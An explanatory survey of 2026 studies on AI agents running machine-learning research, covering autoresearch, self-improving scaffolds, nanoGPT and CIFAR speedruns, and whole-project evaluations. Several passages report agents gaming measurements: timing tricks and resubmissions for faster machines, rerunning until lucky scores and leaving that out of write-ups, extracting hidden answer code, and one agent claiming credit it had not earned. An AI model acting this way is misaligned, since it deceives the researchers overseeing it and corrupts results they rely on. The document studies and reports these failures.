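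Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, as Kahn reports in *The Karpathy Loop* (2026). Together, the 20 changes made training a somewhat larger model 11% faster, so at least some of them were not specific to five-minute runs. A second round cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 1.8 hours to 1.65. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for ideas in a community project for fast GPT training. The agent produced both tuning changes and new architecture code, some of which helped. It chose and built these changes itself after a person had pointed it to a good source of ideas.

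Some critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML, the older field that includes neural architecture search. Karpathy replied that the older search was "totally useless by comparison", because an LLM can write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. Tests by Ferreira and colleagues on the same training task support part of that reply. Their larger Qwen model did better when it could edit the code than when it could only set hyperparameters, so the freedom to write code seems to matter more than any special skill at choosing hyperparameters.

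### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

An LLM agent with this freedom might redesign the network, or it might mostly adjust settings, which conventional software already does well. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) investigates this using 10,469 experiments that two agents, running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried out over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos.

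The agents had less freedom than in autoresearch. They filled in a configuration file, choosing among six backbones (pretrained networks that turn video frames into features), five encoders that combine the features over time, and various losses and training settings. This gave 108,000 combinations, not counting continuous settings. The score was average precision, which is close to 1 when a model ranks real collisions above other clips.

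To separate architecture from tuning, Li grouped the runs by backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = variation between the group averages ÷ total variation in scores

In 838 runs from after the last major bug fix, architecture accounted for 94% of the variation (η² = 0.94) and tuning within an architecture for 6%. But the groups were very unequal in size, and with ten runs from each, architecture accounted for only 50%. Most of the effect also came from choosing V-JEPA 2, a backbone trained on video. All of the top 100 runs used it, and among runs with that backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation.

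Using this number to show that the agents did real architecture search has a more basic problem. It measures how much architecture matters in the runs that were tried, and it would be high for randomly chosen runs too. In Li's second dataset, architecture explained 75% of the variation across 31 randomly sampled configurations, with no LLM involved.

The comparison with other search methods is more relevant.

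| Search | Best score after 50 runs | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents | 0.9852 | 0.9852 | 0.9901 |
| Random search, new configurations | 0.9648 | 0.9751 | not run |
| Random choice among the agents' configurations | 0.9876 | 0.9897 | 0.9944 |
| Bayesian search among the agents' configurations | 0.9874 | 0.9910 | 0.9949 |

(These scores must come from a different evaluation than the 0.9245 that Li gives for the best configuration overall.)

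The last two rows, where the agents do worse, aren't a fair test because both methods picked from 3,003 configurations that the agents had already produced, including good ones they found late. The second row is fairer, and the agents lead there by 0.02 after 50 runs, but they had a head start. The count begins after the last bug fix, when the agents had thousands of earlier results and had known about V-JEPA 2 for ten days, while random search began with nothing. Random search also got all its top results with V-JEPA 2. No Bayesian search generated its own configurations, so the experiment cannot show whether an LLM beats a good conventional method.

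Four bugs complicate the results further. The evaluation code loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 experiments were scored on contaminated test data. The program also ignored the agents' choices of loss and feature pooling, and it processed videos differently in testing than in training. Fixing the bugs raised the best score from 0.848 to 0.925 within three days. The agents had repaired 52 of 64 crashes at the first attempt, but these bugs caused no crashes, and people had to resolve them. For most of the 27 days, the agents drew conclusions from experiments that did not test what the configuration files specified.

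### An outer loop that rewrites the search method

Qu and Lu took Karpathy's loop and added an LLM that changes how the loop searches. They used the same DeepSeek model at every level and gave each run 30 five-minute experiments. They fixed the depth and width ratio of the model being trained, so Karpathy's loop could adjust only the other settings.

After every five experiments, a strategy step reviews the results. It freezes settings that the agent has changed several times without success and suggests others to try. After the tenth and twentieth experiments, another step rewrites the search program. In four calls, the LLM reads the program and proposes mechanisms from fields such as combinatorial optimisation, picks one, specifies it and writes the code. The system installs the new code if it loads and otherwise restores the old version.

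| Version | Reduction in bits per byte, three runs | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 ± 0.002 |
| With the strategy step | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 ± 0.006 |
| With the strategy step and new mechanisms | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 ± 0.030 |
| With new mechanisms only | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 ± 0.031 |

The full system's average gain was five times the plain loop's, while adjusting the search parameters alone gained nothing. Nearly all of the difference comes from the discovery that the default batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update, was too large for Qu and Lu's GPU. Halving or quartering it allowed more updates in five minutes.

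The plain loop missed this because the LLM first tried a larger batch, and when that failed, it kept returning to the same two other changes, with up to 22 rejections in a row. The strategy step made this worse by freezing the batch size after the failed increase. In one successful run, the LLM wrote a tabu search, which blocks settings close to those recently tried. In the other, it wrote a mechanism that forced the agent to vary different settings in turn. Both made the agent try changes it avoided by default, much as LLMasTool's random choices offset the LLM prior.

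However, the last row of the table weakens this explanation. Qu and Lu report that the new mechanisms in those runs were never successfully applied or validated, yet two of the three runs still found the smaller batch. In total, two of the three runs with working mechanisms found it, compared with two of the nine runs without. If the mechanisms had no effect, a split at least that favourable to them would still occur about 24% of the time. The null result for the strategy step is also based on only three runs, although that step froze the batch size, which is a clear reason why it could fail.

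The outer loop did not find anything new about training, since Karpathy's instructions for smaller machines already recommend lowering the batch size a lot. It may still have helped the agent get past a bad habit.

### AIDE²: rewriting the research agent

An agent's scaffold is the code around the LLM that controls what input it gets, which tools it can use and what it tries next. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an early agent that edits its own scaffold, in the hope that better coding would help with later edits. AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports what AIDE² found in eight days.

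AIDE² has two loops. The inner loop runs a research agent that improves code for tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent engineering, with a dollar budget for each task. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's past scaffolds and their grades, then rewrites the best one. The rewrite may change how the research agent chooses which solution to work on, what it remembers, what its prompts contain and which solution it submits. The tasks, budgets and acceptance rule are fixed. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average grade, so the outer loop is also a hill climber. The grade comes from private data, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by overfitting to the scores it can see.

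The LLMs stay the same too. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the scaffolds and Gemini 3 Flash runs every agent under test. With the LLM and the budget fixed, a higher grade should come from a better scaffold and not from a stronger model or more compute. Keeping the models fixed is also practical, because the outer loop can test a new scaffold as soon as it has written it, whereas changing a model would require further training, and the weights of both models are private. The drawback is that the loop can only make better use of abilities the model already has.

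In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent treats the choice among five broad strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", as a bandit problem, the kind LLMasTool handles with Thompson sampling. Every fifth step, it also continues the best solution under a different strategy. Like Qu and Lu's outer loop, AIDE² added ways to stop the search from refining one idea for too long. It also replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which made prompts about seven times shorter on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others. Since the budget is in dollars, shorter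 prompts can leave more money for experiments.

One of the additions, a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions with a lucky score, never changed a choice. Another patched a scoring script that crashed when a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a repair, and it probably was one, but part of the rise in the grade may come from fewer scoring failures instead of better research.

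The tests on four other benchmarks are therefore more convincing. The final agent matched or beat Weco's production agent on all of them, including one in weather forecasting, which was unlike any task in the run. Progress was not steady, as an earlier version did better than the final one on two of the four. Reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured score without achieving the real goal, also became less common. In 38 tests, the agents optimised small GPU programs in isolation, and the researchers then checked whether the programs were also faster in real training. The starting agent hacked the reward in 55% of the tests and the final agent in 32%. The production agent did so in 39%, which is only about three tests more than the final agent.

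Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on which agent does the rewriting. During the eight days, Weco's production agent wrote every new scaffold. Srikanth and colleagues separately tested an improved agent in that role, in what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and used the production agent for three more. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The improved agent got near its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. The loop therefore produced a better research agent, but the test did not show that this agent was better at improving agents.

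### What checking costs

In AIDE², testing a new scaffold takes many more resources than writing it. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this kind of resource use for several methods that improve an agent while it works through a series of tasks. They define the recursive self-improvement (RSI) tax as all the tokens an agent uses to improve itself, including those used on updates it later rejects.

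The researchers ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna on 105 programming tasks from seven software projects and 89 tasks in a computer terminal. They scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task. They sorted the tokens spent on improvement into writing an update, gathering and analysing experience for one (exploration), and rerunning the agent on completed tasks to decide which version to keep (verification).

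The baseline is a note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the LLM revises the note using the tasks that failed, and the agent adopts the new version without testing it.

| Method | What it updates | Mean accuracy (%) | Total tokens (billions) | Verification, share of RSI tax (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | nothing | 54.5 | 0.93 | no tax |
| Short note | one note | 59.2 | 0.95 | 0 |
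| ReasoningBank | memories | 53.6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Meta-Harness | scaffold | 57.1 | 2.55 | 74.8 |
| RRSI | scaffold | 54.9 | 2.73 | 93.6 |
| EvoSkill | skill files | 55.4 | 3.04 | 78.1 |

For the three methods that test their updates, verification made up most of the RSI tax, and the total tax exceeded the cost of doing the tasks in every setting. Updates that no later task used accounted for 24% of the tax for RRSI and up to 53% for Meta-Harness.

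The note did at least as well as these three methods with about a third of the tokens. Its lead in accuracy is less certain, because each method ran on each set of tasks once per model. In two of the four settings, it led Meta-Harness by one task.

These percentages would not necessarily hold for self-improvement in general. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt EvoSkill to a changing series of tasks, and their version retests its old skills at every update. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, the retesting alone took 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the tasks themselves. Token counts also don't translate directly into money, because providers often charge less for input they have already processed, and input made up about 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill.

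The short series also gives an improvement little time to save as many tokens as it took to make. With DeepSeek on the terminal tasks, Meta-Harness used about 340,000 fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note, but its updates used 578 million. If it had then stopped updating and the saving had lasted, it would have needed about 1,700 tasks to save that many tokens, but it had only 89. A company that runs one scaffold on millions of tasks could easily save that many.

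Research loops cannot save as much compute by skipping the checks. An agent can ignore an untested note, but an untested change to a training script may make the model worse. In autoresearch, the five-minute training run is the check. In AIDE², each grade requires the agent to work through a set of research tasks several times, because the results are noisy. The compute this takes is also why the ignition test remains unresolved. A firm answer would require more 50-step runs, and the final agent from each would have to be tested on the outside benchmarks.

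## Week-long optimisation runs: the nanoGPT speedrun and related tests

Autoresearch keeps a change after a single better training run, so it can keep changes that did better only by chance. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as efficiently as possible, is a harder test of the same kind, because entrants have already found many of the easy improvements and a result counts only after repeated training runs. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 worked on one version of the speedrun for more than a week. It closed about four fifths of the gap between a tuned starting script and the best public result, but did not invent a fundamentally new method.

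### The competition

Entrants in the nanoGPT speedrun train a model with 124 million weights until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. In the main version they may change almost anything, and the fastest time on eight H100 chips wins. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

METR also rated how original each record was. A shallow change tunes a setting or updates a library, and a moderate one requires expertise to adapt a known technique. A deep change is a novel idea or an unexpected borrowing from another field. A breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt, such as Muon, the training method that narrowed the gap between two of ASI-ARCH's comparison models. Muon began in the speedrun and was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

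Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5, for a total speedup of 31 times. An agent limited to shallow changes could therefore still make a lot of progress on the speedrun, though it would be unlikely to invent a new optimiser like Muon.

Another version, the optimiser track, keeps the network and the data fixed. Entrants may change only the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), its settings and schedule, and the initial weights. The score is the number of training steps, or weight updates, needed to reach the target. Time does not count, so a method can win even if it makes each step slower.

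### 153 runs with 18 models

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds tools for them, describes 153 runs on the optimiser track with 18 models. Each run had eight H200 chips, up to about eight days and no internet access. The agent received the training script, a rulebook and instructions to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and never to stop or ask for input. People set the goal, the rules and the hardware, and the agent chose every experiment.

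| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Length of best run (days) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1% |

The gap runs from the starting script, at 3,290 steps, to the human record of 2,600. For Fable 5, the share closed is

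(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 = 81.7%

Fable needed 17% fewer steps than the starting script. The 2,600 figure was still awaiting acceptance, so the percentages could change. AI may also have contributed to that figure, since an agent had set a record on the same track in May.

The order of the models is less certain than it looks in the table. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so Fable's 35-step lead over Opus 5 could easily be chance. Fable's final lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 comes partly from running three times as long. Extra time cannot explain Fable's 316-step lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran for six days.

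Fable saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the rest of its run, so its progress slowed a lot but did not stop. Results also depend on the starting point. Prime Intellect cites another test, NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips and made less than 10% of the progress that humans had made in five months.

Newer models have done better on smaller versions of the task. In Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, METR reports that the model did markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a "budget" nanoGPT speedrun. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained the models specifically for tasks like this, which would make the gain weaker evidence of general research ability. The same month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at reducing training time on a single H100. OpenAI cautioned that success at this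 small scale does not show that a model can design and run the training of a frontier model.

### What the better runs did differently

In Prime Intellect's study, nearly all the models found similar ideas, such as limiting the size of updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer, and averaging the weights near the end of training. The better runs differed from the rest mainly in how the models tested these ideas.

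A recipe's final loss depends partly on the seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly high estimate of how much the loss varies between seeds. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured this variation for itself, and these runs cluster near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also noticed that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds. An agent that knows this can compare two recipes on the same seed and detect differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect.

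Measuring the noise plausibly contributed to the better results, but this does not prove it, since a stronger model would probably do other things better as well. Weaker models often rejected a whole family of methods after one seed, or treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful normalisation step because of bugs in its own code. Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran the full eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it.

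They also went back to ideas that had failed, since a failed test shows only that a change did not help the recipe used at the time. After the recipe changed, Opus 5 set a new record by again tuning β₂, a setting that controls how long the size of past gradients affects the optimiser's updates. When single changes stopped helping, Fable tried pairs of changes that were each harmful alone but helped together. Autoresearch's loop would usually miss such pairs.

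The strongest models also removed parts that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record after a new normalisation step made them useless. Agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiment kept adding components and rarely removed any. A thorough round of removals with Claude Opus 4.7 improved its record by about 20 steps.

Some agents built small simulations before using the GPUs. Kimi K3 did this for a calculation inside Muon, which tries to make an update equally strong in every direction. The strengths are the update's singular values, and Muon moves each one towards 1 by repeatedly applying

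p(x) = ax + bx³ + cx⁵

With the usual values of *a*, *b* and *c*, six rounds left the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13. K3 used a simulation to find values that brought the strengths within 0.001 of 1 in precise arithmetic. But the loss in real training was slightly worse with these values, at 3.28895 instead of 3.28684, so K3 rejected them.

### Why no run invented a new method

Every ingredient of the winning recipes resembled something already in the literature. Prime Intellect could not tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the speedrun, which steadily rewards small improvements.

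The records set by people suggest that the competition is not the whole explanation. By METR's classification, a third of the main version's records from January 2025 to March 2026 had a core idea that originated in the speedrun. Agents had contributed to four records by April 2026, all with shallow or moderate ideas that built on existing techniques. One agent, Station, found that the program had been silently ignoring a setting for months. However, METR points out that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, since many recent human records look similar.

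Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested originality more directly. For two weeks in the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked on the optimiser track and could read other entrants' published code. They did about 10,000 training runs, and Opus reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. But in one session the rules required every idea to be new, and neither agent could improve on the baseline.

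Opus's best recipe relied on Contra-Muon, a method that a human entrant had published. Opus found it only because Prime Intellect had restarted the run, which led the agent to look at new entries. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress but also when agents broke the rules or got stuck on one method. Opus often declared the search exhausted and waited for instructions, which left it idle for about 22 hours in its first session.

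In August, without internet access, Opus 4.8 got no lower than 3,018 steps and Opus 5 no lower than 2,920, roughly what Opus 4.7 had managed when it could draw on other people's ideas. The comparison is rough because the rules and running times differed, but access to recent human work seems to have helped about as much as using a newer model.

### Agents and people on the same budget

METR (2026) also compared agents with people in dollar terms. It gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days on the main version, starting from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. In reruns, Opus 4.8's changes made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5's about 1% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting.

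METR estimates that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an LLM's estimates of the work behind each record. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. For Opus 4.8 this is about $3,300, which would pay for a 1.3% improvement by a person (3,300 ÷ 2,500). With a larger budget, the person would achieve more than the agent.

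The estimate depends heavily on the cost of human labour. If a 1% improvement took only $1,000 of labour, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and if it took $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The comparison also counts the agents' GPU time but not the contributors'. Experiments made up about 70–90% of the agents' spending, partly because METR gave them continuous access to 32 chips, which they probably used inefficiently.

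METR's RE-Bench showed a similar pattern in 2024 with seven machine-learning engineering tasks. Given two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts they scored about twice as high as the agents. METR explains this kind of crossover by suggesting that agents quickly find the types of improvement they are capable of finding, so running the same agent again adds little. Fable made about half of its improvement after the first day, which would be hard to reconcile with a very early plateau, but Prime Intellect did not estimate what the same progress would have cost with people.

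### Gaming the measurement

Agents that spend days optimising one metric have many chances to improve it without improving the research. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some agents stopped runs much too early, and some exploited being able to choose how many training runs to include in the statistical test. An agent that can keep adding runs until the average looks good is more likely to pass by luck.

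For the August study, Prime Intellect therefore fixed the test. To claim a record, an agent has to run a command that trains the recipe eight times on seeds it cannot change. A program that the agent cannot edit then accepts the claim only if the average loss is below 3.27859, slightly under the official target of 3.28. The margin makes the chance of passing by luck alone about one in a thousand. For an average of eight runs, that implies

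3.28 − 3.27859 ≈ 3.09 × σ ÷ √8, so σ ≈ 0.0013

Here σ is the standard deviation between single runs, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 3.09 standard errors once in a thousand times. If the agent needed only a single run, a recipe with a true average of exactly 3.28 would get below the stricter line about one time in seven. Because of the stricter test, the starting script counts as 3,290 steps, not the 3,250 on the public leaderboard.

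Another LLM audited every run hourly. It found no cheating in hundreds of reports, and Prime Intellect eventually stopped using it.

Agents can still fit their solutions too closely to the target when the test is fixed. In METR's experiment, GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, which made the last steps faster. Opus 4.8 kept training past the planned end and stopped at the first check that met the target. The speedrun's maintainer would reject both changes as brittle, and judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth keeping. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of how the program loads data, which gained about 0.4%.

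Fable made much more progress in a CIFAR-10 speedrun, where the goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one A100 chip as quickly as possible. Researchers gave Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five runs each, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. The starting record was 1.98 seconds.

| Version of Fable's best solution | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Starting record | 1.978 |
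| With legitimate changes only | 1.828 |
| With preparation moved outside the timed period | 1.766 |
| With faster machines selected as well | 1.726 |

The last two rows show specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Fable prepared the altered training pictures before the clock started, although the starting record counted that work in its time. It also resubmitted solutions for another chance at a faster machine. In one run it added a 60-second pause before timing began to let the chip cool, which saved about 9 milliseconds.

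In its notes, Fable used the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, so it apparently recognised that the other tricks did not improve training. It often turned to them after declaring the work complete, when the surrounding program prompted it to continue until the budget ran out. Prime Intellect also told its agents never to stop, but it scored them by the number of training steps, which does not depend on a chip's speed or temperature.

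The legitimate improvement of 7.6% came mainly from progressive resizing. The network trains first on pictures shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and later at the full 32 × 32. Small pictures contain less information, so training takes slightly more passes, but each early step is much faster. Researchers had long used this technique on larger pictures, but it was new to the public CIFAR speedrun. On METR's scale it would probably count as moderate, since Fable adapted a known idea to a new setting. Fable found some form of progressive resizing in four of its five runs.

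Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the 1.98-second record, so the researchers let them start from an older solution. They then improved their scores by about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that the researchers had deliberately made longer than necessary. Both models considered progressive resizing but never tried it. In one run, Opus wrongly recalled that the existing solutions already used it.

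To find Fable's real improvement, the researchers had to remove the timing tricks and run the solution 200 times. They could not have relied on Fable's own account. In one run, Fable made no real progress and spent about 60 rounds trying to be assigned a faster machine, yet in its final report it took credit for central parts of the solution that the researchers had given it at the start.

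## Whole research projects: InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people set the target and the rules, and the agents only had to choose experiments. A whole research project also requires deciding which idea is worth testing, what evidence would settle the question, and when to give up. Two tests from 2026 left more of these decisions to agents. In InnovationEval, from the research institute Epoch AI, agents had a score to improve but had to invent the training method. In the shadow evaluations, led by a team at Princeton University, agents received only a research question and had to choose even the data and the measurements. In both tests, the agents ran experiments competently but fell far short of the human researchers.

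### The method that agents had to match

InnovationEval's target is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method for post-training, the training an LLM gets after it has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning on code or mathematics usually gives one reward for each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter et al., 2026) points out that this makes credit assignment very hard. A program of 300 tokens may fail because of one of them, but all 300 get the same reward, and training doesn't use the error message that explains the failure.

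SDPO uses that message by making the model its own teacher:

1. The model writes an answer *y* to a problem *x*.
2. It receives feedback *f* as text, such as an error message or a correct solution.
3. The same model, now with *f* in its prompt, goes back over the answer and calculates which token it would favour at each point.
4. Training moves the original predictions towards these better-informed ones.

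*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), a paper that builds on SDPO, gives the loss as

loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y before t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y before t) )

Here π is the model's probability distribution for the next token, and KL measures how far the first distribution is from the second. KL is zero when the two are identical. Training changes only the first distribution.

Suppose a loop runs one step too far because the model wrote "<=" where it needed "<". Without the error message, the model gave "<=" a probability of 70% and "<" 30%. With the message, it gave them 10% and 90%. This token adds 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) ≈ 1.03 to the loss, while tokens on which the two distributions agree add nothing. Most of the correction therefore falls on the mistake, and the method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

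### About 15% of the paper's gain

Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them for a new post-training method that would beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. The test compared gains in performance, so they did not have to rediscover SDPO.

On a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and part of the gain came from a trick that Epoch ruled out of scope. Without the trick and at similar training times, it achieved 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

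Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, much as some speedrun agents had taken advantage of being free to choose how many runs to count. The transcripts show that both models knew this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models also wrote at length about mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

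GPT-5.6 Sol has gamed other tests too. In a June evaluation on software tasks, METR (2026) detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had run in the same agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A person therefore has to check every research result, which uses up some of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

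While Epoch was finishing its report, newer models came out that had probably learned about SDPO in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so at least part of the shortfall probably comes from difficulty implementing ideas rather than coming up with them.

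A percentage based on one target paper is hard to generalise. SDPO may be an unusually hard or easy idea to find, and another paper could give a very different figure. The task also stops measuring discovery once a model knows the paper, so Astra's higher score is no evidence that newer models are better at inventing methods. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five conference papers, withholding each paper's method but leaving its data, baselines and scoring code. Its results depend less on a single idea, but those papers are also public, so a model may already know them. Epoch plans to repeat its test with other target papers.

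### Research questions from two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of known answers by using two papers that were not yet public and were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent the main question of each paper and asked the paper's own authors to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing the study.

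The Personas question was whether researchers can break an LLM's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The TabPFN question was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old. The alarm has to work without the right answers for the new data, and it should not go off when a change in the data doesn't reduce accuracy.

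Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program, and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and full web access. It could start subagents and send its drafts to several AI reviewers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
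| Overall | 2 of 6, reject | 1 of 6, strong reject |

David Africa of AISI, who graded the Personas paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected most to the TabPFN paper's central claim. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked better than existing methods, and concluded that no such signal existed.

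The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce every result. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent found the cause and fixed it. People had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it could not resolve, so they underestimated the agents' engineering.

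Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa also considered one result significant, which was that a model can learn the style of a misaligned AI without starting to give harmful answers.

Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The team found five cases of subagents inventing or misreporting results, and the main agent caught all five. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up, but it reported an honest negative result when the team later gave it the TabPFN question. One plausible reason for the difference is that a lucky rerun can help an agent beat a single score but is less useful in a paper for expert readers, though both evaluations had only a few runs.

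### Five ways the projects failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of the runs and identified five recurring failures.

| Failure | An instance |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what makes publishable research | The Personas agent picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting words from a list |
| Uncreative response to problems | Ten rounds of AI review of the TabPFN paper all ended in "weak reject", and the agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims |
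| Ineffective backtracking | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, with about 110 hours left |
| Poor awareness of resources | The TabPFN run ended with 59% of its model credits unspent |
| Instruction drift | Both papers ran onto a tenth page, despite a limit of nine |

The failures with resources and instructions look the easiest to fix, because an ordinary program can enforce a page limit or restart an agent that stops early. But the team's robustness check suggests that such fixes may not be enough. The team reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, and restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It again ran experiments too small to support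 a conclusion and contributed nothing new. It did find a real dataset whose data had shifted to a new source or setting, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

A lack of information explains the other three failures less well. In about 15 rounds of the agents' own reviewing, the AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and they raised many of the points that the human graders made later. One review called the hand-picked traits "the friendliest possible case", but it listed this alongside many minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. Both agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone.

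If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could train agents on their verdicts. The shadow evaluations cannot show whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

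### How fair the tests were

The two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents would succeed. Before the runs, 12 collaborators estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", with a median of 30%. If that was the true chance for each paper, both would still be rejected 0.7² = 49% of the time. The probability of getting only rejections would not fall below 5% until there were nine papers. The logs are more informative because similar failures appeared in all five runs (two pilots, the two main runs and the Codex check), though these runs covered only two questions.

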